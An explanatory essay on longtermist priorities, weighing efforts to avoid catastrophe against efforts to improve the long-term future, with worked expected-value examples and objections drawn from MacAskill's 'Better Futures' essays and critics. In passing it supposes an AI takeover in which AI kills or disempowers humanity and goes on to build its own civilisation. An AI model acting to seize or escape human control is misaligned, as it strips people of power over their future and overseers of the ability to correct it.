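Public support is easier to build for reducing catastrophic risks than for improving the quality of the long-term future. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. Few people would pay much to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. That neglect should leave more easy improvements for newcomers, but it could also be a sign that few people will ever support the work.

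The size of a point also depends on how the scale is defined. One point of *v* is 1% of the value of a best feasible future, which *The Basic Case for Better Futures* defines as one so good that the chance of doing better is one in 10,000. If that future is far better than anything people now imagine, even one point could be an enormous change and very hard to achieve.

### When control and quality move together

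The simple comparison treats *p* and *v* as independent, but badly run societies might both lose control more easily and make worse use of it if they kept it. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* imagines two equally likely worlds:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Value if people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run world | 38% | 1% |

The average value is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected value of the future they have saved is only

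0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

about a fifth of the average. Preventing catastrophes is then worth much less than it first appears.

The relation could also run the other way. If the best possible AI software is extremely efficient, AI could advance quickly and be harder to control, but people who kept control could do more with each computer. The worlds where people are most likely to lose control would then be unusually valuable if they kept it. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* describes this as less likely than the first pattern, but debatable.

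Measures to improve control may also directly reduce the value of what follows. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies could prevent some disasters while making it easier for a few people to take power. Suppose such a restriction raises *p*, the chance that people keep control, from 0.8 to 0.85 but lowers *v*, the value of what follows if they do, from 0.2 to 0.18. The outcome, *p* × *v*, then falls from 0.16 to 0.153. A measure that raised both, such as slowing development to give engineers and legislators more time, would avoid this trade-off.

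### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Another objection is that most human choices make no predictable difference in the very long run. People in the year 1000 could not have known how a law or a war would affect life today. Extinction looks like an exception, because no later event could bring humanity back. If this objection is right, people who care about the far future should work only on preventing extinction.

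*Persistent Path-Dependence* replies that this reasoning would not justify preventing an AI takeover. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover must believe that a civilisation run by people would be better, which is a prediction about the quality of the far future. According to the essay, there is no strong reason to accept this prediction but reject every attempt to compare, say, American and Chinese domination of the world.

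Even extinction may not settle the long-term outcome, because another civilisation could replace humanity. According to the essay, if only humans and a few other mammals died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50% and independent, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. Preventing extinction is then worth about a quarter as much as it would be if no replacement were possible, provided that the replacements would be as good as people.

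These replies show that the objection applies more widely than its supporters may like, but not that anyone can predict which choices are good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* accepts that some events this century could have extremely long-lasting effects, but finds no evidence that people can predict whether those effects would improve the future. For example, ruling out half of all possible futures leaves their average value unchanged if good and bad ones are removed in equal proportion.

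That criticism is strong against detailed plans for the far future and weaker against efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship. People can reasonably expect a world that can correct its mistakes to do better than one that can't, even if they don't know what the mistakes will be. The advice to keep options open relies on this more modest prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, since a society that kept every option open might later choose something terrible.

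Lock-in can matter even if it doesn't last forever. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is still long enough for an early decision to affect almost everyone who ever lives on Earth. People who care mainly about the next few decades have less reason to consider such long periods. For them, a takeover that killed everyone alive would matter more than most ways a surviving society might fall short of its potential.

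MacAskill estimates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, and that more than half of that reduction will come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, probably long after both the transition and the years after it had ended.
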